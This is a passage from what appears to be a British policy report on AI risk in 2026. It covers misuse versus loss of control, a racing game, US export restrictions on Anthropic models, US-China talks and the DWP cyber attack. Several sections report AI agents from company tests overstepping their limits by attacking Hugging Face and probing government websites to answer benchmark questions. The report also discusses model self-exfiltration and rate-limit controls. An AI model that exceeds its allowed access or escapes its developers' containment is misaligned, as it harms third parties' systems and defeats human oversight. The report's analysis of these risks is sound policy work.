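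Mistaking either problem for the other does harm. If a developer treats a misaligned model as a case of misuse, it will ban one customer's account while the same model keeps running for everyone else. If it treats a criminal's attack as a malfunction, it may retrain the model for months while the criminal switches to another one.

### Where remedies conflict, and where one helps with both

Restricting a powerful model to a few trusted firms is an obvious way to reduce misuse. According to NEPIC, the American government believed that Claude Mythos could help hackers find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Suppose that one customer in 100,000 would use such a model for a serious attack. A public release to ten million customers would reach about 100 attackers, while a release to 20 vetted firms would probably reach none.

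But those 20 firms would have a power nobody else had to find weaknesses in the software of their competitors and of governments. Most would presumably report what they found, but outsiders would find it hard to check. Ministers might also have to rely on the same firms for advice about how dangerous the model was. The restriction would therefore make an attack by a stranger less likely but a seizure of power by insiders somewhat easier.

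Its effect on loss of control is mixed. Fewer firms would run agents, so there would be fewer chances for one to go wrong. But fewer independent researchers could study the model, and outsiders have found several problems that developers had missed or not disclosed, including the messages on the German wiki.

The restriction's benefits and dangers both depend on how long it lasts. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind closed ones at hacking, the restriction would delay attackers, and preserve the chosen firms' advantage, for about that long. That may be long enough for defenders to fix their most important systems, but is probably too short for anyone to take over a country. The balance would change if the leading models pulled much further ahead. The government could reduce the danger by requiring an end date, including hospitals, universities and public bodies among the trusted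 users, and having someone outside the firms keep records of how they use the model.

Testing can also create a conflict, as the incidents of summer 2026 showed. Testers need to know what bad actors could do with a model, but the more freedom they give it, the more they rely on the test environment to contain it.

Protecting a model's weights helps with both risks. The European Commission's code uses a single definition of exfiltration for a thief who copies the weights and a model that copies itself out. It suggests limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. With a limit of one gigabyte an hour, copying one terabyte of weights would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If staff noticed the unusual traffic within a day, less than 3% of the weights would have gone. The calculation is the same whether a foreign spy or a misaligned model is doing the copying.

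However, a company's leaders could lift the restriction, and it is irrelevant to a model whose developer has already published its weights. It also does nothing about agents that cause harm without copying themselves, as those at Hugging Face did. Least privilege is more useful against such agents, and it too works whether the agent is misaligned or an outsider has hijacked it.

### Why investigators may not know at first

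The victim of a cyber attack sees what the attacker did but usually not why. On 17 June 2026, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US and Canadian Government Sites* (2026). In the 40 seconds before they tried to get round the site's filters, the agents entered strange codes for American states. To the department's security staff, this could easily have looked like a criminal testing the site for weaknesses.

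The best clue to the agents' purpose was the data they were looking for. Transluce, the research firm that found the attempt, noticed that it matched a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in a Google test of web research. A criminal would have little use for those figures, so the agents were probably trying to answer the question. This does not identify who ran the agents, since other companies can use Google's test. Reuters' *AI Agents Tried To Hack A Canadian Government Website, Research Firm Says* (2026) adds that the tactics used against the Canadian archive resembled earlier activity that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI. Transluce still would not confidently blame OpenAI for either attempt. It reported its findings to the US department on 25 September, more than three months after the event.

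British investigators now face a similar problem with the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham told MPs that "the speed and nature of the activity" showed that the attackers had used AI. Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or an agent had carried out the attack itself, according to Martin's *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026). Downing Street was more cautious, saying only that the evidence suggested AI. The Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, said his department believed the attack was deliberate and malicious. The government has not named a suspect or said which agency concluded that AI was involved. The NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre are investigating, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026).

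Speed is evidence of automation, but not of whose aim the attack served. A criminal's tool and a misaligned agent can both try thousands of passwords a minute. Misuse is the more likely explanation, because the NCSC had just reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks by people, and the government may have evidence it hasn't published. But Hugging Face also suffered what looked like a determined attack, and learned only days later that the agents behind it had come from a test at OpenAI.

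The decisive evidence is often in an AI company's records, which is where Anthropic found its own incidents. A victim can't order a search of those records and may not know which company to ask. If the attacker ran an open-weight model privately, there will be no such records. Criminals may also learn to make their attacks look like the work of a stray AI agent, for example by searching for harmless statistics during the attack.

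Organisations under attack can disconnect the affected systems, keep the logs and change stolen passwords before they know whether a person or a stray AI agent is responsible. The next steps depend on the cause. If the attacker is a person, it may be better to watch them quietly for a while to learn who they are. If it is a stray agent, watching gives it time to do more damage, and the quickest way to stop it may be to call the company that runs it. In the first hours, investigators would be wise to pursue both possibilities and ask the main AI companies to search their records immediately.

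## Effects on relations between states

When a government fears AI or suffers an attack that used it, its response can affect other countries more than the original danger did. The consequences of how people, firms or states react to a risk or incident are called second-order effects. Out of fear, states may weaken safety rules, escalate a cyber attack into a military confrontation, or cut off another country's access to AI. Fear can also lead rivals to negotiate. Parts of each process happened in 2026, but the worst outcomes are still forecasts.

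### Racing: how fear of a rival can weaken oversight

If a government believes that a rival may soon build AI powerful enough to give it a decisive lead in hacking or weapons, the government may relax its safety tests to save time. If the rival notices and does the same, both countries end up using less well-tested systems, and neither has gained on the other.

A simple game with invented figures shows why two governments might do this even though both would regret it. Each can either be careful, holding back models until someone has tested them properly, or race. If both are careful, each gets 10 points. A state that races alone gains a lead worth 4 points, and its rival loses 4. Each state that races also adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 100 points, so it lowers both states' expected scores by 3 points.

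| | State B is careful | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A is careful** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 3, B gets 11 |
| **State A races** | A gets 11, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Racing gets A 11 points instead of 10 if B is careful, and 4 instead of 3 if B races. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. So both race and get 4 points each, when they could have had 10 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

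In this game, a state does better by racing when the value of the lead (L) is greater than the extra harm it expects to suffer, which is the added probability of catastrophe (p) multiplied by the damage to that state (D). Here L is 4 and p × D is 3, so racing is better. Once p rises above 4%, each state does better to be careful, even if it distrusts the other completely. At 5%, for example, p × D is 5. Experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ by far more than a percentage point or two, so one well-informed government could put p at 3% and race while another put it at 5% and did not.

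Leaders value a lead largely because they fear that a rival government would deliberately misuse one. The damage that might make them hesitate comes more from loss of control, because a system that nobody controls could harm the country that built it. If leaders expected only foreigners to suffer, they would leave that harm out of D and race more readily.

Trump has cited the race with China as a reason for dropping a measure on AI. Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), published at the end of May, reports that he called off the signing of an executive order hours before the expected ceremony. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead". His remark fits the game's logic, but it doesn't show that the order would have made AI safer or that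 China relaxed anything in return. Four months later, Trump agreed voluntary commitments with AI companies, so the fear of losing to China had not ruled out every form of oversight.

The game is also played only once, while real governments watch each other for years. If each promised to be careful for as long as the other was, a state that broke the deal would gain 1 point in the first year and lose 6 in every later year. That would deter cheating only if the other side could detect it, and satellite photographs can show a data centre but not whether a safety test was skipped. If one state's lead settled the contest within a year, the other would also have no later years in which to punish cheating.

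A lead may be worth less than leaders think, particularly if a rival can steal the models behind it. A government that races without protecting its models could then take on the danger of racing but have to share the benefit with its rival. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If the risk of theft halved the value of the lead to 2 points, being careful would be the better choice even with p at 3%.

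A rival state may not be racing to build military AI. Two experts quoted in Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026), Verdi and Khlaaf, said there was no public information suggesting that China had integrated AI into its military in any way. Armed forces keep secrets, so this is weak evidence that China has not done so, but it is a reason to ask for evidence from people who justify military AI by pointing to a rival's programme. Companies, which build most of these systems, also have a commercial reason to exaggerate a foreign threat if they want fewer rules.

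Britain is not a player in the two-state game. It would suffer in a catastrophe, but no British-owned company is close enough to the frontier to take the lead. Britain is therefore better off if both leading states are careful. It has little control over what either does, but it can influence what they believe about p by testing models and publishing the results. It could also help develop ways for each state to check whether the other is keeping a promise.

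### Blame: how an AI-run attack or a false report could start a conflict

The victim of an AI-run attack may not know for days whether a government, a criminal gang or a runaway AI agent was responsible. If hospitals or power stations are failing, leaders will be under pressure to act, and the obvious suspect is a government they already distrust. If they retaliate against the wrong government, its leaders will see an unprovoked attack and may hit back.

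Suppose officials think there is a 70% chance that a hostile state was behind an attack, a 25% chance that criminals were, and a 5% chance that a stray AI agent was. If they retaliated against that state at once, they would have a 30% chance of hitting the wrong target. It would help to wait for AI companies to search their records, but the results might come too late, since OpenAI took 12 weeks to tell Australia about the breach of its website.

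Identifying whose agent it was might not end the dispute. The Australian government was dealing with a company from an allied country, but if the same agent had broken into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe American assurances that nobody had ordered the break-in. A government that had ordered an attack could also blame an agent acting on its own, an excuse that has been plausible since summer 2026.

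No mistaken retaliation of this kind has come to light. The closest real case began with a false intelligence report rather than an attack. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN reported on 18 September that American forces had prepared earlier in the year to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East that they believed was carrying nuclear weapons components.

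*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives more of CNN's account. In spring 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo list. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI to turn the findings into a report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and personnel were preparing to board when a closer review exposed the mistake and officials called off the operation.

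CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not say what the ship was really carrying. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is a judgement about how China would have responded to a boarding that never took place. If the sources are right, the case shows that an AI system's mistake can pass through several people and set military forces moving before anyone checks it.

This was an accident with an element of passive loss of control, because people acted on a conclusion they had not properly examined. A well-written report may also have made thin evidence look stronger than it was. People still had control, since a review stopped the operation. Nobody intended harm, so this was not misuse, and the chatbot was not pursuing an aim of its own.

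Someone could set off the same sequence deliberately with forged evidence. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads the command where the analyst worked, warned in August that malign actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026). Leaders who distrust digital evidence might also dismiss a true warning.

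Leaders who consulted AI during a crisis might get dangerous advice. Euronews cites an early version of a King's College London study in which chatbots almost always threatened to use nuclear weapons in a war game. The study is weak evidence about how a real crisis would go, because a chatbot in a game faces no consequences and leaders can ignore its advice. But it is a reason to test such systems carefully before relying on them for military advice.

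Misuse probably causes most of the attacks that could lead to a confrontation, since states and criminals attack computer systems constantly. Loss of control makes those attacks harder to interpret, because an AI system acting without any government behind it could also be responsible. The NCSC links most serious incidents affecting Britain's national infrastructure to states, so British officials will naturally suspect a hostile state first. They will usually be right, which could make it harder for them to recognise an attack by an AI system acting on its own. Britain also exchanges intelligence closely with the United States, so British analysts could receive a report like the one about the ship and mistake it for independent confirmation of their suspicions.

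In the British debate, the ship incident has been cited as a reason to attend to present dangers. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) lists the false report among the tangible harms that AI has already caused, which it contrasts with forecasts of human extinction. Strictly speaking, the incident was a near miss rather than a harm, but it is still stronger evidence than a forecast.

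### Dependence: how Britain lost access to American models

A country that relies on foreign AI can lose access to it when the supplier's government becomes worried about misuse. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to switch both models off for every customer to be sure of complying.

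The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. According to the company, the technique essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, and could assess only the evidence it had seen. But if its description is accurate, the government cut off the models over an ability that defenders use every day.

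The ban lasted less than three weeks. By 15 June, Downing Street was lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, according to Ingham's *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (2026). The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some "trusted" American firms were the first to regain access. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the restrictions. Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026) explains that, in return, Anthropic agreed to tell the American government about malicious activity, to find and fix security risks, and to help write standards for later models.

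American customers lost access too, which gave Washington a strong reason to end the ban quickly. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. A developer with such controls could cut off foreigners while Americans kept access, and a future ban could then last much longer.

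*Science diplomacy* (2026), published by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a week after the ban ended, warned that Britain might be unable to rely even on its allies for access to technology. Dame Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, told MPs on 9 July that the ban was a "watershed moment" that proved there was a "kill switch", according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). The committee wanted ministers to define technological sovereignty, identify the supplies Britain depends on most and use the results to guide investment and government purchasing.

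Keir Starmer, then the outgoing Prime Minister, had refused to publish a list of technologies that needed British investment because doing so would be "telegraphing our specific vulnerabilities to hostile actors" (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’*, 2026). The committee replied that secrecy was unlikely to hide much from Russia or China but left British technology companies uninformed. It suggested sharing sensitive details in confidence with Parliament's intelligence and security committee, which would answer much of Starmer's objection.

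The committee also criticised the government's idea of sovereignty as "leverage", according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Under the government's idea, Britain need not own every part of a technology if it has something its suppliers want. A speaker in a parliamentary debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026) gave the example of Britain leading on protein folding, which might make an American company less willing to cut Britain off in a quarrel over Greenland.

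The events of 2026 are mixed evidence that Britain has leverage. AISI's testing was useful to American companies, and it had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Britain still lost access in June. In September, AISI itself began to lose early access to models. Anthropic did not offer it Claude Mythos 5.1, according to a Financial Times report discussed in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026). Dacombe describes AISI's earlier access as a form of patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, their government.

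Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relays Politico's report of the request and a senior American official's explanation that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". AISI had tested Fable 5 before its release in June, so either the policy was newer than the official implied or it had allowed British testing once the Americans had finished. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Butcher adds that the change followed private lobbying by Narayan, which suggests that Britain had some leverage.

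Building more data centres in Britain would not by itself secure the country's access to computing power. Oxford researchers estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1% of the world total. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) explains that foreign companies run most of the rest through a control plane, the software that manages the servers. If those companies or their governments restricted access, the machines could become unusable while still in Britain.

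The researchers recommend that Britain take control of the computing power needed for critical national functions. They also propose developing advanced AI with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. They think no middle power is likely to reach the frontier alone. A consortium would take years to build, though, and its members would have to agree on who could use the results and who could cut off another member's access. In the meantime, British organisations could keep open-weight models as a backup. Many of the best are Chinese and somewhat less capable than the leading American models, but no foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on a British-controlled computer.

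The restrictions of 2026 came mainly from concern about misuse, but they can make loss of control more likely by denying AISI access to a new model. AISI is one of the few outside groups able to notice if the model misbehaves.

### Cooperation: what rivals and companies have agreed

In the racing game, both states lose if both race, so both could gain from a deal, but each must first believe that the danger is real. The Chinese leadership increasingly seems to believe this. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative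 Chinese outlet.

The American government announced a dialogue with China on AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, after a summit in September, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The title can mislead British readers, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, not just for superintelligence in the usual sense, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

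Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for both countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Officials on either side could therefore deny it or interpret it differently.

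Even in writing, that promise would be hard to check and might achieve little. A person who approves every target a system suggests still takes part in the decision, and people were involved at every stage of the operation against the Chinese ship. The incident channel is more modest but probably more useful. It would let one government ask the other about an attack before retaliating, without requiring either to reveal its models or slow their development. It will work only if officials answer promptly and the other side believes them. Feng's article quotes Chinese analysts calling for cooperation with the United States on AI safety, a small example of how a near miss can strengthen the case for talks, though a state newspaper also has an interest in publicising an American mistake.

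The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is a written but voluntary agreement between the American government and AI companies. Butcher describes it as self-regulation. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so companies may have to hire auditors before those standards are settled.

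The accord could still affect other states. If its audits were thorough and their results public, foreign governments would have better evidence of how carefully American companies behave, and China would have less reason to assume those companies were careless. Even if the audits were weak, the US government could cite them when resisting stricter rules abroad.

The European Union relies on legal powers rather than promises to regulate AI. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

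According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to use these powers, possibly within weeks, to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's agent incidents. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The powers are set out in law, but the plan to use them is known only from press reports. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the Act, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

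An investigation could force companies to contain their tests better, and they would probably make the same changes everywhere. British organisations would then benefit from safer tests without having had any say in them. An investigation could also lead to a dispute with Washington, or persuade a company to delay releasing its models in Europe. British ministers could come under pressure to take sides in a transatlantic quarrel while depending on American models.

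Fear of losing control of AI drives these efforts more than fear of misuse does. Rival governments may each want to keep the ability to use AI against the other, but neither gains from a system that nobody can control. The accord also covers misuse, since outside auditors could examine a company's safeguards as well as its ability to contain its AI agents.

Britain is not a party to the US-China talks, the accord or the EU's enforcement. In September, Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked what discussions the government was having with other countries about international regulation of superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield, replying for the Foreign Office, mentioned AISI's work with its foreign counterparts and an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI, which Britain chairs and whose members include the United States, the EU and France. He did not mention any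 negotiations on rules. Burnham, who wants a G20 agreement in 2027, has since acknowledged that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit that November, according to The Straits Times. For now, Britain's most practical contribution is its technical work on measurement, which would be needed to check whether rivals' models stay within any limits they agree on.

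## Effects on everyday life

On the evening of 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an attack on its computer systems and took many of its services offline. The DWP pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, so the shutdown affected millions of people. The attack is the clearest British example so far of how misuse of AI might affect the public, although the government has not explained what part AI played.

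### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The next morning, the Department for Work and Pensions reported only a "cyber incident" and said it had withdrawn services as a precaution (*Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, 2026). On Saturday it confirmed that someone had deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access (Pylas, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*, 2026).

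Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* lists nine benefits whose online systems may have been unavailable, including Universal Credit, the state pension and Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps disabled people with extra costs. The outage also affected Tell Us Once, which bereaved families use to report a death. The 8.4 million people on Universal Credit could not open their online journals, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026), which credits the figure to The Independent.

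Payments mostly continued, at about 2.5 million a day. At first this barely tested the department's ability to pay, because Friday's payments would have gone out earlier in the week, department insiders told The Guardian, according to the news aggregator Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*. Some claimants reported missed or late payments, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*. On 1 December the Liberal Democrat MP Steve Darling asked how many payments the department had missed each day, in a question recorded in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The department has not published a figure.

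Staff did some of the online services' work by hand. Self-employed people on Universal Credit must report their earnings every month, and UK Parliament's record of another question shows that they had to do this at a jobcentre or by phone. The department put 600 extra people on its phone lines and promised not to penalise claimants for anything the attack had stopped them from doing.

Universal Credit came back online on 2 December, six days after the attack, but the online services for pensions and PIP stayed down. The department still could not check new claimants' identities online, according to *Universal Credit Website Back Online* (Carter, 2026). The next day, *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reported that access might still be intermittent. The department also said that nobody would lose money because of things they could not do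 during the outage.

That promise may be hard to keep for some disabled people. Citizens Advice says people can ask the department to backdate most claims to the day they first tried to apply, but not claims for PIP, Disability Living Allowance or Attendance Allowance. People could still claim these benefits by phone, so the department might argue that the outage had not stopped them. But someone who needed five days to get through by phone would lose five days' money, or about £71 of a benefit worth £100 a week. Citizens Advice tells callers to write down when they rang and how long they waited, which would help them dispute the loss.

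Little is known about AI's part in the attack. Martin reports that Burnham began one answer to MPs by saying the evidence indicated the use of AI tools and ended it by "confirming" an AI-enabled attack, without adding any evidence. By early December, investigators had not said publicly how the attackers got in or how they had used AI. Narayan said on 2 December that nobody yet knew whether a foreign state was responsible.

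The department has found no evidence that anyone took customers' data, although some of the affected systems held it. A few days is a short time to rule out theft. Burnham has ordered an urgent investigation, and the department will hold an expert-led review to find lessons for the rest of government.

The attack affected claimants in the same way whether a person or an AI agent had typed the commands. AI matters more for how often such attacks happen. Lucy Powell, the education secretary, expects attacks on government departments to become "potentially more frequent", according to The News International's *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks* (2026). Suppose a department would once have had a six-day outage every ten years, an average of 0.6 days a year. If AI made such attacks five times as frequent, the average would rise to three days a year, and staff would have only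 two years between attacks to repair and improve their systems.

### What earlier attacks cost people

In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests and other pathology services for the National Health Service (NHS) in London. The cyber attack delayed more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and planned procedures, as Murray (2026) told MPs in *2026 Statement on the Government Cyber Action Plan*. A year after the attack, King's College Hospital's NHS trust said that one patient had died after several things went wrong, including a long wait for a blood test result caused by the attack.

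The London borough of Kensington and Chelsea was without its benefits system from November 2025 to early June 2026, much longer than the DWP was, according to the council's *Cyber security attack FAQs*. The council has restarted Housing Benefit payments, which help people on low incomes with their rent, but some may still be wrong because of a large backlog of unanswered correspondence.

These two attacks show what disruption does to people, though they are not evidence about AI, since nobody has shown that the attackers used it. They also help explain why the DWP attack was less harmful than it might have been. The department could keep paying people while its websites were down, but a hospital can't safely carry out many operations without blood tests. A government that wants to protect the public from AI-assisted attacks should therefore find out which services have no workable substitute,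 as well as which are easiest to hack.

Attacks can also damage physical goods. Pylas reports that several British meat suppliers said their fridges had warmed up overnight in the autumn of 2026, after hackers targeted software used by supermarkets across Europe. Pylas does not say whether those hackers used AI.

### The costs of safety measures

As far as anyone has disclosed, most of the disruption at the DWP came from the department's own precaution rather than damage by the attackers. Other organisations have made the same choice. In August 2026, Cambridge University Press took some systems offline after an attack and apologised in *Protecting our systems* (2026). Shutting down is worthwhile if the expected harm from staying online exceeds the cost of the shutdown. For example, if a shutdown cost £20 million and a theft of records would cost £1 billion, shutting down would be worthwhile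 if the chance of a theft was above 2%.

Faster attacks could make precautionary shutdowns more common. Staff have time to investigate before closing a service if an attacker needs a week to move from the first computer to the important records, but they may have to close it first if an AI agent needs only an hour. Some alarms will be false, and the public will still lose the service while staff investigate. Loss of control could also affect people this way, because a stray AI agent from a company's test could cause the same shutdown as a criminal.

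The public can also lose access to AI. When the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic's customers lost both models for almost three weeks. A small firm that used one of them to answer customers' emails would have had to find another model or hire people. Larger organisations face the same problem if they automate work and no longer employ the staff who used to do it. Switching suppliers may not help if the new supplier's product runs on the same model.

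A government could also pause a model that had started to behave dangerously, and the hospitals, schools and councils that relied on it would all lose it at once. No British government has ordered such a pause. Organisations that had kept a manual alternative, as the Department for Work and Pensions did with its phone lines, would be best able to cope.

People might also face more identity checks. Since 2025, OpenAI has asked some business developers for a government identity document before they can use its most advanced models. Companies might extend such checks to ordinary users to keep out banned criminals or, if there were another export ban, to separate Americans from foreigners. Honest users would then have to hand over more personal data, which criminals could steal, and people without a passport or driving licence might be excluded. Whenever an identity-checking system failed, everyone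 who needed it would have to wait, as new Universal Credit claimants did in December.

Security also costs money. The Budget committed another £500 million to AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. That is roughly £7 per person in Britain. Companies will probably pass some of their own security costs on to customers, but nobody has measured how much they have passed on so far. A retailer with £10 billion in annual sales that spent an extra £50 million a year on security would need to raise its prices by 0.5% to recover the cost. Most shoppers would not notice an increase that small. Small firms might have to raise prices by more, because some security costs are the same whatever a firm's size.

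Officials have also begun asking households to prepare for disruption, and in October the government updated its advice in the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026). The campaign asks people to store enough food, water and medicine for three days without essential services, and lists cyber attacks as a possible cause of disruption, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Emergency Preparedness Guidance Urges Supplies for Disruptions Including Cyberattacks* (2026).

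After the DWP attack, Narayan suggested on BBC radio that people consider opening a second bank account, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*. Narayan also said British banks were among the best protected in the world. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates banks, had recently warned that October had more cyber incidents than any other month in the past 18, and 52% more than the previous high in that period, in May 2025. It was also the second-highest monthly total in five years. These figures cover all cyber incidents, whether or not the attackers used AI.

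A second bank account is useful only if it stays available when the first fails. If each of two banks had a 1% chance of being unavailable on a given day, and the failures were unrelated, a customer of both would be locked out of both accounts about one day in 10,000. If both banks relied on the same supplier and that supplier failed, the customer would be no better off than with one account. People also need money to put in the second account and to buy three days of spare food, so the advice is least useful to those with no savings, many of whom depend on the DWP.

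The table separates the effects that people have already felt from those that are still projections.

| Effect on the public | Status | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations withdraw services as a precaution | Has happened | DWP, November 2026 |
| Customers lose the strongest AI models | Has happened | American restrictions, June 2026 |
| Companies check identity before giving access to a model | Has happened for some developers | A projection for ordinary users |
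| Taxpayers fund more security | Government has committed the money | The Budget |
| Officials ask households to prepare | Has happened | Advice on supplies and bank accounts |
| Shops and banks raise prices to pay for security | Projection | Likely, but unmeasured |
| Public services lose an AI system that a government has paused | Projection | Would follow from an emergency pause |
| Attacks on government departments become more frequent | Projection | Powell's warning |

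### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics of the British debate think politicians spend too much time on disasters that may never happen. Breese describes legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with harm AI already causes, such as damage to mental health. The research behind that example found that people who used AI daily were more likely to have symptoms of depression. But unhappy people may turn to AI more often, so the link does not show that AI use causes depression.

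The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, has more substantial evidence. It began an inquiry in July 2025, held ten sessions with witnesses and received more than 70 written submissions. In September 2026 it reported that people were using AI to:

- create sexualised deepfake images of women and girls
- profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people
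- flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause
- recognise people's faces in public places without their consent.

The committee also found that people harmed by AI often have nowhere to seek help. Many laws and regulators cover some part of AI, but no single body coordinates them, so some victims will get no redress. Developers can use contracts to pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though these are often less able to spot or prevent a problem. The committee wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

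This is good evidence that the harms are real and the law is patchy, but it does not show how many people each harm affects or that warnings of catastrophe caused the neglect. The committee says that the government has focused on AI's benefits for economic growth, while taking important steps against some risks, "especially around national security". That supports the critics' complaint that security risks have received more attention than discrimination or privacy. But it also suggests that ministers' enthusiasm for growth may have delayed new protections more than fear of extinction did.

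*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

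So having one of the two worries does not seem to make people worry less about the other, at least shortly after they read a headline. The experiments did not test whether this holds for governments, and it may not, because ministers have limited time and Parliament can pass only a limited number of laws a year. Specialists' time is limited too, and one who spends a month testing whether a model can hack a network can't spend that month checking recruitment software for bias.

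### Testing the claim that weak oversight causes both

People who worry about extreme risks often argue that there is no need to choose between tackling today's injustices and tackling the danger of a later catastrophe, because companies cause both by releasing systems that nobody outside has checked. Software that flags workers for discipline is a useful test of this view, because it can cause injustice without anyone intending it and without being powerful.

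Suppose an employer uses such software on 10,000 workers, of whom 100 have broken the rules. The software flags 90 of those 100, along with 2% of the 9,900 innocent workers. The employer receives 288 names, of which 198, or more than two-thirds, belong to innocent people. A developer could truthfully advertise that its product clears 98% of innocent workers, and a manager might then assume that nearly everyone on the list was guilty.

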